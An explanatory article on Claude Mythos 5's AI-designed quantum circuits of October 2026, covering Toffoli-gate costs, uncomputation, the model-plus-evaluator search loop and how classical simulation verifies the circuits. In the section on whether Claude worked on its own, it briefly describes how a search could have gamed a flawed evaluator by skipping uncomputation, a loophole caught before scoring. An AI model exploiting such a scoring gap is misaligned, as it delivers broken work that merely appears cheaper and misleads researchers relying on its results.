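# Claude Mythos 5's quantum circuit designs of October 2026

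## What did the researchers report, and how is a quantum circuit's cost counted?

A quantum computer computes with the states of quantum systems such as single atoms. The program it runs, called a quantum circuit, is a fixed list of small operations on its memory. On October 15, 2026, four researchers from the AI company Anthropic, Harvard University and the quantum-computer maker QuEra Computing reported that Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5 had designed circuits for eight building blocks of quantum algorithms. Their preprint, *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026), describes a search in which the model proposes designs and a separate program, the evaluator, tests and scores them. In seven of the eight tasks, the circuits need less memory (fewer qubits) and fewer of the most resource-intensive operations (Toffoli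 gates) than the best earlier designs. In the eighth, the search found a new way to do modular inversion on a quantum computer, based on a classical method called divsteps that had been impractical on quantum computers. Modular inversion means finding the number that, multiplied by a given number, leaves remainder 1 on division by a fixed modulus. With modulus 7, the inverse of 3 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves remainder 1 on division by 7.

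Andi Gu, of Harvard's physics department and the Harvard Quantum Initiative, led the work as a member of Anthropic's STEM Fellows Program. Alek Kemeny, a quantum physicist at Anthropic, mentored Gu. The other two authors are Susanne Yelin of Harvard and Mikhail Lukin, who is at both Harvard and QuEra. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), the company's October 16 account, reports that some of the gains were an order of magnitude or more and suggests that practical quantum computers could arrive sooner as a result. Because Anthropic is describing its own product, it matters that outsiders can check the claims. 林 (2026), in *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？*, a report for a Taiwanese news site, notes that the team released its code and test rules with the preprint.

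The eight circuits are subroutines, not complete quantum algorithms. Most perform tasks that a laptop handles easily: evaluating a numerical function, decoding an error-correcting code, doing arithmetic with remainders, or looking up an entry in a table. Gu and colleagues chose them because a few such routines account for most of the cost of many useful quantum algorithms. Khattar, Rubin and colleagues (2026) at Google share this view. In *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations*, a preprint dated a week later, they observe that the costly subroutines in many algorithms make no internal use of arbitrary quantum interference. These subroutines are classical logic, and they are costly because they have to run on quantum data.

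The results are designs and cost estimates. The team did not run the circuits on quantum hardware. Today's machines have hundreds to thousands of error-prone qubits and are too small for many of the algorithms that use these subroutines.

### Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Its system card, *Claude Fable 5*, describes Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model, the most capable Anthropic had trained up to then. Fable 5 has safeguards that limit its use in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work. According to announcements on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, this access was suspended for a time, then export controls were lifted and a set of US organisations regained access with the government's approval. Mythos 5.1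 and, in November 2026, Mythos 5.2 have since replaced Mythos 5, again for vetted organisations. Few outsiders could therefore repeat the search with the same model, but testing the circuits it produced doesn't require access to it.

### Qubits, gates and circuits

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the unit of quantum information, can also be in a superposition of the two, which physicists write as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The numbers α and β are called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and ends the superposition. Engineers build qubits from single atoms, superconducting circuits or particles of light.

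Several qubits together have one amplitude for every possible string of 0s and 1s, so 10 qubits have 1,024 amplitudes and 300 qubits have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. An operation on the qubits acts on all those strings at once, but a measurement returns only one string, so the results for all of them can't be read out. A quantum algorithm is useful when its steps make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up. This is called interference, and its fragility accounts for much of a circuit's cost.

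A gate is an elementary operation on one, two or three qubits. The NOT gate swaps 0 and 1. The controlled-NOT, or CNOT, flips a target qubit when a control qubit is 1. The Hadamard gate turns 0 into an equal superposition of 0 and 1, and turns that superposition back into 0. A circuit is a sequence of these gates, not a piece of wiring.

Physical qubits make errors too often for long calculations. An error-correcting code spreads the information of one qubit over many physical qubits, so that the machine can detect and correct errors as it runs. The encoded qubit is called a logical qubit. Qubit counts below refer to logical qubits unless otherwise noted.

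### Why Toffoli gates are the unit of work

The Toffoli gate acts on three qubits. It flips the third, called the target, if the first two are both 1, and otherwise changes nothing.

| Control a | Control b | Target before | Target after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

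If the target starts at 0, it ends as "a AND b". Applying the gate a second time restores the original target in every row, so the gate is its own inverse and loses no information.

Arithmetic requires the Toffoli gate or an equivalent. NOT and CNOT gates alone can only compute exclusive-ors, that is, whether an odd or even number of certain bits are 1. When two one-bit numbers are added, the sum digit is the exclusive-or of the inputs, so CNOT gates suffice. The carry is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is an AND, so it needs a Toffoli gate. Adding two n-bit numbers takes about n ANDs, and schoolbook multiplication takes about n².

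Those ANDs are also the hard part to carry out physically on an error-corrected machine. In the surface code, a widely studied error-correcting scheme, NOT, CNOT and Hadamard gates are comparatively easy to carry out on encoded qubits. General quantum computing needs at least one more kind of gate, usually the T gate, which shifts the phase of the 1 state by an eighth of a turn. For each T gate, the machine has to prepare a special quantum state to high purity and then use it up, which takes extra qubits and time. In *Halving the cost of quantum addition*, a widely used result of 2018, Gidney assumes that T gates account for most of the resources used in computing with the surface code, and shows how to write an AND into a spare qubit with four T gates.

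A Toffoli gate corresponds to about four T gates. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026), a later preprint on AI-designed circuits, uses this ratio in its comparison with an earlier design. Counting Toffoli gates and ignoring NOT and CNOT gates is a rough convention, but for circuits made mostly of arithmetic it captures the operations that use the most resources.

### No branching and no erasing

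Gu and colleagues name two constraints on these circuits that ordinary programs don't have. First, a quantum circuit can't read an intermediate value to choose the next step, because the value may be in a superposition of 0 and 1, which reading it would destroy. Second, it can't overwrite or throw away a temporary value, because every step has to be reversible, meaning that the input could be worked out from the output.

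A small example shows both. Suppose a circuit has to flip a qubit t when three other qubits, a, b and c, are all 1. A Toffoli gate has only two controls, so the circuit uses a spare qubit s, which starts at 0. The table shows the case where a, b and c are 1 and t starts at 0.

| Step | s | t | Qubits in use | Toffoli gates so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | not yet in use | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1. Toffoli with controls a and b, target s | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
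| 2. Toffoli with controls s and c, target t | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 3. Toffoli with controls a and b, target s | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| End, with s free for reuse | not in use | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The circuit uses three Toffoli gates and at most five qubits. An ordinary program for the same job would check a and stop if it is 0, which happens in half of all cases. But the quantum circuit performs all three gates whatever the inputs are.

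Because a quantum circuit cannot branch, adding an "else" adds gates. Suppose that when a and b are both 1, t flips if c is 1, and that otherwise t flips if a further qubit, d, is 1. An ordinary program executes only one of the two cases. The circuit needs a Toffoli gate for each, one that acts when s is 1 and one that acts when s is 0, which brings the total to four Toffoli gates on six qubits. The same is true of much larger branches, so a special case that arises for one input in a million needs as many gates as one that arises for half of them. Gu and colleagues point out that when a task tolerates a small rate of failure, a designer can make the circuit considerably smaller by leaving out the parts that handle rare inputs.

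A designer can also rearrange a circuit to use fewer Toffoli gates. In the "else" example, the circuit can first flip t if d is 1, whatever the value of s, using only a CNOT gate. If s is 1, the flip should have depended on c instead, so the circuit corrects t by flipping it when c and d differ. CNOT gates can compute whether they differ and restore c afterwards, so one Toffoli gate replaces two. The Toffoli count drops from four to three with no extra qubits, and the circuit computes the same function. The eight tasks have much more room for such rearrangements, including changes to the underlying algorithm.

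### Why temporary values need cleaning up

Step 3 in the table is needed even though t already has the right value by then and s is only scratch space. Leaving s as it is after step 2 would ruin the surrounding computation.

Let b be 1, c be 0 and t be 0, and let a be in the equal superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. Since c is 0, the circuit should leave everything as it found it. With all three steps it does, and a Hadamard gate on a would then turn a back into 0 with certainty. Without step 3, s still holds a copy of a, and the two qubits share the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. They are entangled: neither has a state of its own any more. A Hadamard gate on a now produces

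(|00⟩ + |10⟩ + |01⟩ − |11⟩)/2,

where the first digit is a and the second is s. Measuring a gives 0 only half the time. The two terms in which a is 1 should have cancelled, but they differ in s, so they can't. Every output bit of the subroutine was correct, and the larger algorithm would still have failed. Forcing s back to 0 without regard to its value doesn't help either, because the lost information leaves the same damage behind.

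Uncomputation returns temporary qubits to their starting state by running steps backwards. In its plain form, it roughly doubles the work, because the steps that wrote the temporary value have to run again in reverse.

Khattar and colleagues describe a way to clear s that uses fewer resources when s holds a simple AND. The circuit applies a Hadamard gate to s, measures it, and resets it to 0. The measurement outcome is a random bit that carries no information about a or b. If it is 0, nothing more is needed. If it is 1, the measurement has put an unwanted minus sign on the part of the superposition where a and b are both 1, and a controlled-Z gate on a and b cancels it by adding a second minus sign there. A controlled-Z gate needs fewer resources than a Toffoli gate. With this method, the three-gate example needs only two Toffoli gates.

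This trick is also behind the title of Gidney's paper. Using an AND that takes four T gates to write and none to erase reduced the addition of two n-bit numbers from about 8n T gates to about 4n. For 256-bit numbers, that is roughly 1,024 T gates instead of 2,048. The trick helps only when the circuit can fix the stray sign with few gates. One gate is enough for the AND of two qubits that are still available. If the temporary value came from a long calculation whose inputs have since changed, fixing the sign can mean redoing much of that calculation.

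### Qubits against gates

Temporary values occupy qubits until the circuit uncomputes them, so a designer must repeatedly choose between storing a value and computing it again. The peak qubit count measures storage as the largest number of qubits in use at once. A spare qubit counts once, however many times the circuit reuses it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a calculation has four stages, and each stage needs the previous stage's result. Each stage uses 100 Toffoli gates, whether run forwards or backwards, and writes its result into 10 fresh qubits. The input takes up another 10 qubits. Only the fourth stage's result is needed at the end.

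The obvious design runs stages 1 to 4 and then undoes stages 3, 2 and 1, for a total of seven runs, or 700 Toffoli gates. At its peak it holds all four results and the input, which take 50 qubits. A design that needs fewer qubits runs stages 1 and 2, then immediately undoes stage 1 to free 10 qubits. Next it runs stages 3 and 4 and undoes stage 3. Undoing stage 2 requires the erased result of stage 1, so the circuit runs stage 1 again, undoes stage 2, and undoes stage 1 a second time. This takes nine runs, or 900 Toffoli gates, but the circuit never holds more than three results and the input, so its peak is 40 qubits.

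The obvious design uses fewer Toffoli gates, while the thrifty one uses fewer qubits at its peak. To rank such designs, the search needed a single number to lower. According to 林, that number is the combined cost, which is the Toffoli gate count multiplied by the peak qubit count. The obvious design ranks slightly better, with a combined cost of 700 × 50 = 35,000 compared with 900 × 40 = 36,000 for the thrifty one.

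If the Toffoli gates run one after another, their number is roughly proportional to the running time. The machine has to keep correcting errors on all its logical qubits, even idle ones, throughout that time, so multiplying the number of qubits by the number of Toffoli gates roughly measures how much of the machine a calculation occupies times how long it occupies it. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* uses nearly the same measure, which it calls "spacetime cost", but counts T gates instead of Toffoli gates.

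Still, the product treats halving the qubits as worth exactly as much as halving the gates. Of the two designs above, a machine with 45 logical qubits can run only the one with the worse score. If qubits are plentiful and time is short, the 700-gate design is the obvious choice and the scores hardly matter. 林 reports that the preprint acknowledges that the right score depends on the hardware and the application.

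A comparison that avoids the judgement looks at both counts separately. The trade-off frontier is the set of designs that no other design beats on both qubits and Toffoli gates. Two more invented designs for the four-stage calculation show how it works:

| Design | Toffoli gates | Peak qubits | Combined cost | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 700 | 50 | 35,000 | on the frontier |
| Thrifty | 900 | 40 | 36,000 | on the frontier |
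| Clumsy | 800 | 60 | 48,000 | off it: the obvious design is better on both counts |
| New | 600 | 38 | 22,800 | better than all three on both counts |

The first two circuits stay on the frontier only until someone finds the fourth, which replaces them both. The results on seven of the eight tasks are like the fourth, in that each circuit needs fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than its baseline, the earlier design chosen for comparison. Such a circuit has a lower combined cost whatever weight one gives to each count. Gains in the two counts multiply in the combined cost, so a circuit with half the Toffoli gates and a fifth of the qubits is "10 times cheaper", although neither count has fallen by a factor of 10.

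For modular inversion, the eighth task, Gu and colleagues claim a substantially better trade-off. The search produced several designs, some with fewer gates and others with fewer qubits, so the team's documentation, as 林 describes it, gives no single baseline or overall factor of improvement.

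## How did Claude search for better circuits?

Most automatic optimizers shrink a quantum circuit by replacing small groups of gates with groups that have exactly the same effect but need fewer resources. This keeps the circuit correct at every step, but Gu and colleagues point out that it limits the optimizers to variations on the design they started with. Recent large improvements came from changing several things together: the arithmetic algorithm, the way the circuit represents its data, and the way it cleans up. Such a combined change usually gives wrong answers until all its parts are in place, so an optimizer that can't pass through incorrect circuits never reaches it.

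Gu and colleagues let Claude write any circuit, including one that uses a different algorithm or doesn't work. The evaluator then rejects the failures. This approach is practical only because an ordinary computer can test these particular circuits quickly.

### One round of the loop

The researchers supply a plain-language description of each task. According to 林, the public task files specify the inputs, the required answer, the precision, and the conditions under which a circuit may fail. Claude reads the description and writes a circuit as a Python program. The evaluator checks the circuit and returns the errors and a score, and Claude revises the design.

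Sharma and Lau (2026), two researchers in Singapore, modelled their own loop on this one and described it in more detail in *Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design*. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to design circuits that compute the payoffs of financial contracts, and split the work between two kinds of session. In an ideation session, the model receives the task description and the commands for building circuits, and proposes up to four distinct architectures. Each architecture is a plan that covers which values the circuit keeps, how it does the arithmetic, how it clears temporary values and roughly what resources it will need. The model doesn't write a circuit at this stage.

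A design session then takes up one of these plans. Claude may start from a blank program, or the researchers may let it see earlier programs and the feedback on them. It writes a Python function, and running that function produces the circuit's fixed list of gates. In simplified notation, the three-control example from the previous section would look like this:

```python
def build(circuit, a, b, c, t):
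    s = circuit.new_qubit()
    circuit.toffoli(a, b, s)
    circuit.toffoli(s, c, t)
    circuit.toffoli(a, b, s)
    circuit.free(s)
```

The circuit has three Toffoli gates and a peak of five qubits, so its score is 3 × 5 = 15. Suppose the model deletes the last Toffoli gate. Two gates on five qubits would score 10, but s now stays at 1 whenever a and b are both 1. The evaluator rejects the circuit and reports that a temporary qubit did not return to 0. On the next attempt, the model clears s with the measurement trick, which needs no Toffoli gate, so the circuit passes with a score of 10.

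Real circuits are far longer. One of Sharma and Lau's has 259,386 operations, which would be tedious to edit gate by gate. A Python loop can produce thousands of gates from a few lines, and changing one of those lines changes all the gates. (Python's own "if" can depend on things known in advance, such as the number of bits, but never on the value of a qubit.) Other searches edit gates directly. In *Quantum circuit generation via test-time learning with large language models* (Macarone-Palmieri and Lo Franco, 2026), a model edits a gate list of fixed length, and a simulator scores how entangled the resulting state is. *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (Crichigno and Flammia, 2026) describes two advantages of searching over programs: the search covers ways of constructing a solution, not just single solutions, and one program can combine ideas from several approaches.

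Claude could also investigate before it submitted anything. The public files include reference functions, which are programs that compute the right answer for a given input. Sessions could reportedly query these, run their own tests, and call subagents, which are further model sessions that take over part of the work. Antipov (2026) reports in *53 часа на задачу, над которой ученые бились годами*, written for a Russian security news site, that on one task Claude ran 403 million simulations to find out how much memory a circuit needed in practice.

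Sharma and Lau describe one of their design sessions from beginning to end, for a contract that depends on whether the prices of three assets cross certain thresholds. Claude planned to replace each asset's exact return with a weighted sum of whole numbers, which a circuit can compare with a threshold using few resources. It wrote the circuit, a helper program to choose the weights and thresholds, and an emulator to test them. The first version failed in testing. Claude traced the fault to the helper program, which had allowed a threshold to fall between market paths with the same sum. No circuit of this design could implement such a rule, because it computes only the sum. Claude corrected the helper program and ran it again, and one weight changed from 1,993 to 11,932.

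The repaired circuit passed with 13,661 Toffoli gates and 524 qubits, compared with 16,810 and 556 for the reference design, so the product of its two counts was 1.31 times lower. The session's records show no human repairs. The fault was in the program that chose the circuit's numbers, so a search that only changed gates could not have fixed it.

### Keeping several designs alive

Gu and colleagues call their framework evolutionary. The search keeps a population of candidate programs. In each round, it picks some as parents, makes changed versions of them, and uses the scores of these versions to decide which candidates the next round builds on. Older evolutionary programs make mostly random changes, whereas this framework uses a language model, which can read the parent program and the error messages before making a change.

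The team reportedly searched for better circuits with OpenEvolve, an open-source implementation of Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which combines language models with automated evaluators. Others have also used OpenEvolve in quantum computing. The conference abstract *AI-Driven Evolutionary Approach for Autonomous Quantum Algorithm Discovery* presents an adapted version that searches for better ways to simulate how a quantum system changes over time.

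Such a search can stall. In the blog post *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, Dmytro describes applying OpenEvolve and Google's Gemini 3 Pro to an exercise in speeding up a program. After 15 iterations, which took about half an hour and cost $3, the program ran 68.4 times faster. Another 30 iterations over two more hours barely improved it. Circuit design is a different problem, so these figures don't indicate what Claude's runs cost. But in searches of all kinds, small edits often stop improving a design early on, and then only a different design helps.

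Keeping only the best candidate makes the search more likely to stall. A new architecture is usually rough at first, while the old one has already been refined many times. Selecting by first score will therefore often discard a design that would have become the best with further refinement.

In one of the contests that Crichigno and Flammia ran at the quantum software company Phasecraft, agents built on Claude models competed to find better encodings, which are ways of representing particles such as electrons with qubits. A lower score meant that the simulation needed fewer resources. On the largest problem, the best standard encoding scored 12,020. The first agent's encoding beat the best published value but was worse than that standard encoding. Five later submissions built on it, each adding one idea, and the last scored 10,749. Each agent kept only its own best program as it worked, but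 a shared registry stored every accepted submission with its code and notes, so others could still use the first design.

林 reports that Claude's search also pursued several approaches at once and kept useful candidates. Evolutionary programs often protect this variety by dividing the population into "islands" that only occasionally exchange members. A new candidate then competes mainly with closely related ones until it has had time to improve.

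Claude reportedly preferred known approaches, so the researchers occasionally prompted it to think more broadly. Sharma and Lau ask for several distinct architectures before any code is written, which also encourages variety but doesn't guarantee it. On one of their contracts, seven sessions produced six programs, all from a single family. The last program reduced the Toffoli gates from 28,428 in the starting reference to 8,381, and the qubits from 384 to 269. Sharma and Lau caution against counting six improvements along one line as six independent successes.

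Their work also includes a case where it was better to start over than to adapt an old design. After designing a good circuit for one set of market conditions, they changed the volatilities and correlations. A generic adaptation of the old circuit needed 81,552 Toffoli gates and 640 qubits, and the product of those two counts was 5.58 times that of the reference design. A fresh search found a circuit with 12,685 gates and 547 qubits, which reduced the product to the reference design's divided by 1.35. The old circuit had relied on convenient ratios between its numbers, which disappeared when the conditions changed.

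### The 53-hour run

The best-documented run took about 53 hours. Its task was to build a complete point addition for elliptic curves, the operation that combines two points on a curve. Modular inversion is the part of this operation that uses the most resources.

Claude wanted to use divsteps for the inversion. This method chooses between branches at each step, and a reversible circuit must be able to recover which branch it took. Storing every choice would take many qubits. According to Antipov, Claude proposed recovering the past choices from the numbers the circuit already holds, but its first rules for doing so worked only on small examples. Claude then analyzed the problem mathematically, derived new algebraic relations, and obtained a formula for recovering the earlier steps. It tested the formula numerically and wrote a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

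The evaluator can show that a circuit fails on some inputs, but not why a rule that works on small numbers breaks down on large ones. Claude found the reason by doing mathematics. At least on this task, Claude's ideas came from analysis rather than trial and error, and it used the score to check whether they had worked.

The 53 hours are elapsed time. A search can run many model sessions in parallel, so they don't measure how much computing the result took. They also leave out the time the researchers spent on the task description and the evaluator. For comparison, Sharma and Lau capped their later design sessions at 90 minutes and 100 turns, and got two usable circuits from three sessions. Their problem was easier because their circuits combine known building blocks in new ways, whereas the elliptic-curve task needed mathematics that Claude had to work out first.

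### Did Claude work "largely on its own"?

The phrase is Anthropic's, and whether it is fair depends on which part of the work it describes. According to Antipov, nobody intervened during the ordinary rounds. Claude chose the algorithms, wrote the programs and fixed them. In the elliptic-curve run, it also did the mathematics.

People defined success before the search began. They picked the eight tasks, wrote the specifications, built the evaluator, decided how often a circuit could fail, and chose the combined cost as the score. Scoring by combined cost steers the search towards a low product, regardless of which resource a particular machine is short of. Crichigno and Flammia report each cost separately instead of using a weighted sum, which encourages a search to trade one cost against another.

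Building the evaluator is also harder than it sounds. In one of the Phasecraft contests, the first draft of the evaluator checked only part of a circuit's effect. A circuit that skipped the uncomputation would have passed with half the resources, and a search that rewards low resource use would very likely have found that loophole. A test with a deliberately broken circuit exposed the mistake before any agent had received a score. But this work need not stay with people either. At Phasecraft, an AI agent wrote the evaluator in dialogue with a researcher, who approved it.

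Gu and colleagues describe their evaluator as independent. It is independent of the model, but the team wrote it, so its results are not an outside review.

The role of the researchers' prompts during the search is harder to judge. Both 林 and Antipov describe requests to widen the search that did not point Claude to a particular method. A suggestion to try divsteps, by contrast, would have given Claude the central idea. The requests were still a real contribution. If Claude tended to stay with known approaches, a person who noticed this and said so was doing part of a research supervisor's job.

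In some of Sharma and Lau's early searches, Claude had access to the full repository, and the best result on one side task came from instructions that included hand-written hints. On another task, in four design sessions, Claude read a file containing the identity that made a compact circuit possible. Sharma and Lau disclose all this and say it limits how much credit the model can be given. By comparison, the help that 林 and Antipov describe in the elliptic-curve run was slight.

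Sharma and Lau have some evidence, from their own problem, on whether an automatic search with a good evaluator would have done as well without the model. They ran a fixed procedure that tried six combinations of precision settings on one circuit template and, of the versions that passed, picked the one that used the fewest resources. The procedure made no calls to a language model as it ran. Its best circuit used 19,074 Toffoli gates and 610 qubits, more of both than the reference design. The model-guided search brought the same task down to 7,551 gates and 518 qubits. The comparison is weak because the procedure tried only six settings on a single template, which AI had helped to write. Still, it suggests that the savings came from redesigning the circuit and that tuning its settings would not have been enough.

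The phrase "largely on its own" fairly describes Claude's search for designs, but it would be misleading if applied to the whole project, because four researchers chose the problems and decided what would count as a solution.

### Who can repeat the search?

The team's public GitHub repository, andigu/uncompute, contains the task descriptions, reference functions, circuits and testing tools. It also has the Lean proofs about divsteps, with notes on what they cover. 林 suggests that a reader who knows Python and some quantum computing could start with one task, compare the rules with the circuit, and rerun the evaluation. An ordinary computer is enough for that.

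The search itself is harder to repeat, because it takes many model calls and the computing power to run them, and few outsiders could use Mythos 5. Fable 5 is the nearest substitute, but its cybersecurity safeguards could interfere with the elliptic-curve task, because faster point addition helps break a widely used form of encryption.

Other models can run the same kind of loop. Sharma and Lau ran one with Opus 5.5 in Singapore, but on different problems, so their results don't show whether Opus 5.5 would have found the divsteps design.

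A second search with the same model would probably take a different course, since language models give varied answers to the same prompt. If it failed, that would be evidence about the method's reliability but not against the published circuits, which anyone can test directly. One successful 53-hour run isn't enough to tell whether Claude would usually find such a design or got lucky. Sharma and Lau make no claim about the reliability of their own searches because they ran too few.

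## How can an ordinary computer check these circuits?

One of the elliptic-curve circuits from Claude's search uses 935 qubits at its peak. To simulate a general quantum circuit with n qubits, an ordinary computer has to store 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each possible string of n 0s and 1s. Khattar and colleagues put the practical limit for checking general circuits at roughly 40 qubits, which requires about a trillion amplitudes. A general circuit with 935 qubits would require about 3 × 10²⁸¹. Today's quantum computers are also too small to run the circuit.

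The evaluator avoids the problem by accepting only certain gates. NOT, CNOT and Toffoli gates each turn one string of bits into another. A few other gates leave the string alone and change the sign of its amplitude. A circuit made only of these gates turns each input string into a single string with a sign, so the computer never has to store a superposition. According to 林, the team's evaluator follows one set of bits and one sign for each test. For 935 qubits, that takes about 117 bytes of memory.

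Khattar and colleagues use the same idea and call such circuits "kickmix" circuits. The time per test grows only in proportion to the number of gates. Their simulator packs 64 to 512 tests together in the processor, so one instruction updates the whole batch. It ran 102,400 tests of a decoder circuit in 150 seconds on a single processor core.

### A three-qubit example

Suppose a circuit has to put a minus sign on the amplitude when qubits a and b are both 1, and otherwise change nothing. It uses a temporary qubit s, which starts at 0. A Toffoli gate writes "a AND b" into s. A Z gate then flips the sign if s is 1, and a second Toffoli gate returns s to 0. The evaluator's record for all four inputs looks like this, with the bits in the order a, b, s:

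| Input | After first Toffoli | After Z on s | After second Toffoli |
|---|---|---|---|
| +000 | +000 | +000 | +000 |
| +010 | +010 | +010 | +010 |
| +100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| +110 | +111 | −111 | −110 |

Four short calculations also determine what the circuit does to every superposition, because a quantum circuit acts on each string in a superposition separately and adds up the results. For example, if a and b start in the equal superposition (|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2, the last column shows that they end in (|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ − |11⟩)/2. The tests can therefore use plain strings of bits even though the circuit will later run on quantum data.

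The measurement trick for clearing s uses a Hadamard gate, which would normally split one string into two. But the circuit measures s immediately afterwards, so only one string remains, with a sign that depends on the random outcome. Khattar and colleagues' simulator replaces the measurement with a random bit.

Suppose the designer forgets the controlled-Z gate that corrects the sign when a, b and the random bit are all 1. In a quarter of random inputs, a and b are both 1, and the random bit is 1 in half of those cases, so one test in eight fails. The chance that 100 random tests all pass despite the mistake is less than two in a million.

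### What every test has to check

Khattar and colleagues list three conditions for passing a test:

- The input and output qubits hold the right bits.
- Every temporary qubit is back at 0.
- The phase is right, which in the simplest case means the sign.

According to 林, the Claude team's test for point addition also covers the answer, the phase and the temporary qubits. In Sharma and Lau's search for financial circuits, a separate program simulates the bits, the phases and the corrections after measurements. It also counts the gates and qubits itself, so the score doesn't depend on figures the model reports.

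Checking only the output bits would accept some useless circuits. For example, a circuit that should leave a single qubit unchanged might put a minus sign on the 1 state. It would still turn an input of 0 into 0 and an input of 1 into 1, so comparing the bits would reveal no fault. The error appears when the circuit is placed between two Hadamard gates and the input is 0. The first gate turns 0 into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, and if the circuit left that state unchanged, the second gate would turn it back into 0. The unwanted sign changes the state to (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, which the second gate always turns into 1, the wrong answer.

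A leftover temporary value does similar damage, as in the earlier example where a spare qubit still held a copy of a. The evaluator can detect this by checking the temporary qubits at the end of the test.

A circuit could otherwise avoid that check by resetting a used qubit to 0 partway through. Because a reset does as much damage as leaving the value there, Khattar and colleagues' simulator flips the sign at random whenever a circuit resets a qubit that holds a 1. The phase check then fails in half of those cases, so it soon detects a circuit that often discards such values.

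Tests like these are also useful for circuits designed by people. In *Validation of Quantum Elliptic Curve Point Addition Circuits*, Papa (2025) used classical simulation and unit tests to find four inconsistencies in a published point-addition circuit.

### How many tests are enough?

When a circuit has few possible inputs, as in the three-qubit example, the evaluator can try them all, which is as good as a proof. This is impossible for point addition, because a 256-bit elliptic curve has about 10⁷⁷ points and even 100,000 tests cover almost none of the possible inputs. Instead, the evaluator tests randomly chosen inputs to estimate how often the circuit fails.

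Suppose a circuit fails on a fraction ε of all inputs. The chance that it passes N random tests is (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−εN) when ε is small. This chance drops to 5% when εN is about 3. So if a circuit passes all N tests, its failure rate is below about 3/N at 95% confidence. For 100,000 tests, that is 0.003%. Sampling works on a problem of this size because the bound depends on the number of tests, not the number of possible inputs.

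But 95% is a weak standard for an automated search. If a search submitted 1,000 circuits that each failed on 3/N of inputs, about 50 of them would pass all N tests by luck. Khattar and colleagues allow only a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance, about 3 in 10³⁹, that a circuit above the stated failure rate passes. This raises the bound on the failure rate from 3/N to about 89/N. The same number of tests therefore supports a weaker claim about the circuit, but the claim holds up against any realistic number of attempts.

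The Claude team's rule for point addition is different again, because it allows some failures. 林 reports that the evaluator runs 100,000 samples and accepts a circuit with up to 20 failures, or 0.02%. This table shows what different results imply about the true failure rate:

| Random tests | Failures | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Upper bound at Khattar and colleagues' standard |
|---|---|---|---|
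| 10,240 | 0 | 0.029% | 0.86% |
| 102,400 | 0 | 0.0029% | 0.087% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 0.029% | 0.15% |

The last row is the worst result that still passes the point-addition test. The limit of 20 applies to the sample, so passing doesn't guarantee that the circuit fails on at most 0.02% of all inputs. A circuit with a true failure rate of 0.03% would still pass about one run in 28. This matters little in practice because 0.03% is hardly worse than 0.02%, but the permitted rate is best treated as approximate.

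The cost figures involve no such uncertainty, because the evaluator counts the Toffoli gates and the peak number of qubits directly.

### Why allow failures at all?

A circuit that is allowed some failures can leave out work that only rare inputs need. The point-addition circuit that 林 describes repeats the basic step of its inversion method 533 times, although the worst possible input could need up to 590 repetitions. Stopping at 533 cuts the repetitions by almost a tenth, and inputs that need more count toward the permitted failures.

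The decoder Claude designed for an optimization algorithm also fails occasionally, as its task permits. According to Antipov, about one run in 10,000 fails because it needs more memory than the circuit reserves. Only some of the eight tasks allow failures, and each task's rules set the permitted rate.

A subroutine in a quantum algorithm acts on many inputs at once, so one that fails on 0.02% of inputs makes a small part of every run wrong, rather than spoiling one run in 5,000. Khattar and colleagues calculate that if the failure rate is ε, the probability of any final measurement result changes by at most 2√ε, which is 2.8 percentage points for ε = 0.02%. The square root appears because a part of the superposition with probability ε has an amplitude of size √ε, and it is the amplitudes that interfere.

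That bound is for one use of the circuit, and a quantum attack on elliptic-curve cryptography uses point addition many times. In the worst case, the errors from different uses line up and add directly, so ten uses could shift a probability by 28 percentage points, and after about 35 uses the bound no longer guarantees anything. If the errors are unrelated, their total grows with the square root of the number of uses, so 100 uses produce only ten times the error of one. It is reasonable to expect unrelated errors in point addition, where the inputs keep changing, but the 100,000 tests don't establish this because each test covers only one addition.

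Some loss of reliability is tolerable because the final answer is often easy to check. An attack on elliptic-curve cryptography produces a candidate for the secret key, and a laptop can quickly confirm whether it is right. If it is wrong, the attacker runs the algorithm again. An algorithm that succeeds 80% of the time needs 1.25 runs on average, so accepting that failure rate reduces the total work if it saves more than a fifth of the work in each run. For some of their benchmarks, Khattar and colleagues include the extra runs caused by failures in the score.

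The same allowance would be much harder to justify in a subroutine whose mistakes nobody could detect afterwards.

### Inputs that random tests miss

A circuit can pass every test and still fail on an input that matters. For example, the usual formula for adding two points on an elliptic curve divides by the difference of their horizontal coordinates. If the two points are the same, that difference is zero and the formula breaks down, so a complete program needs a separate rule for this case. On a 256-bit curve, a random test has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of hitting it, so a circuit without the rule would almost certainly pass 100,000 random tests.

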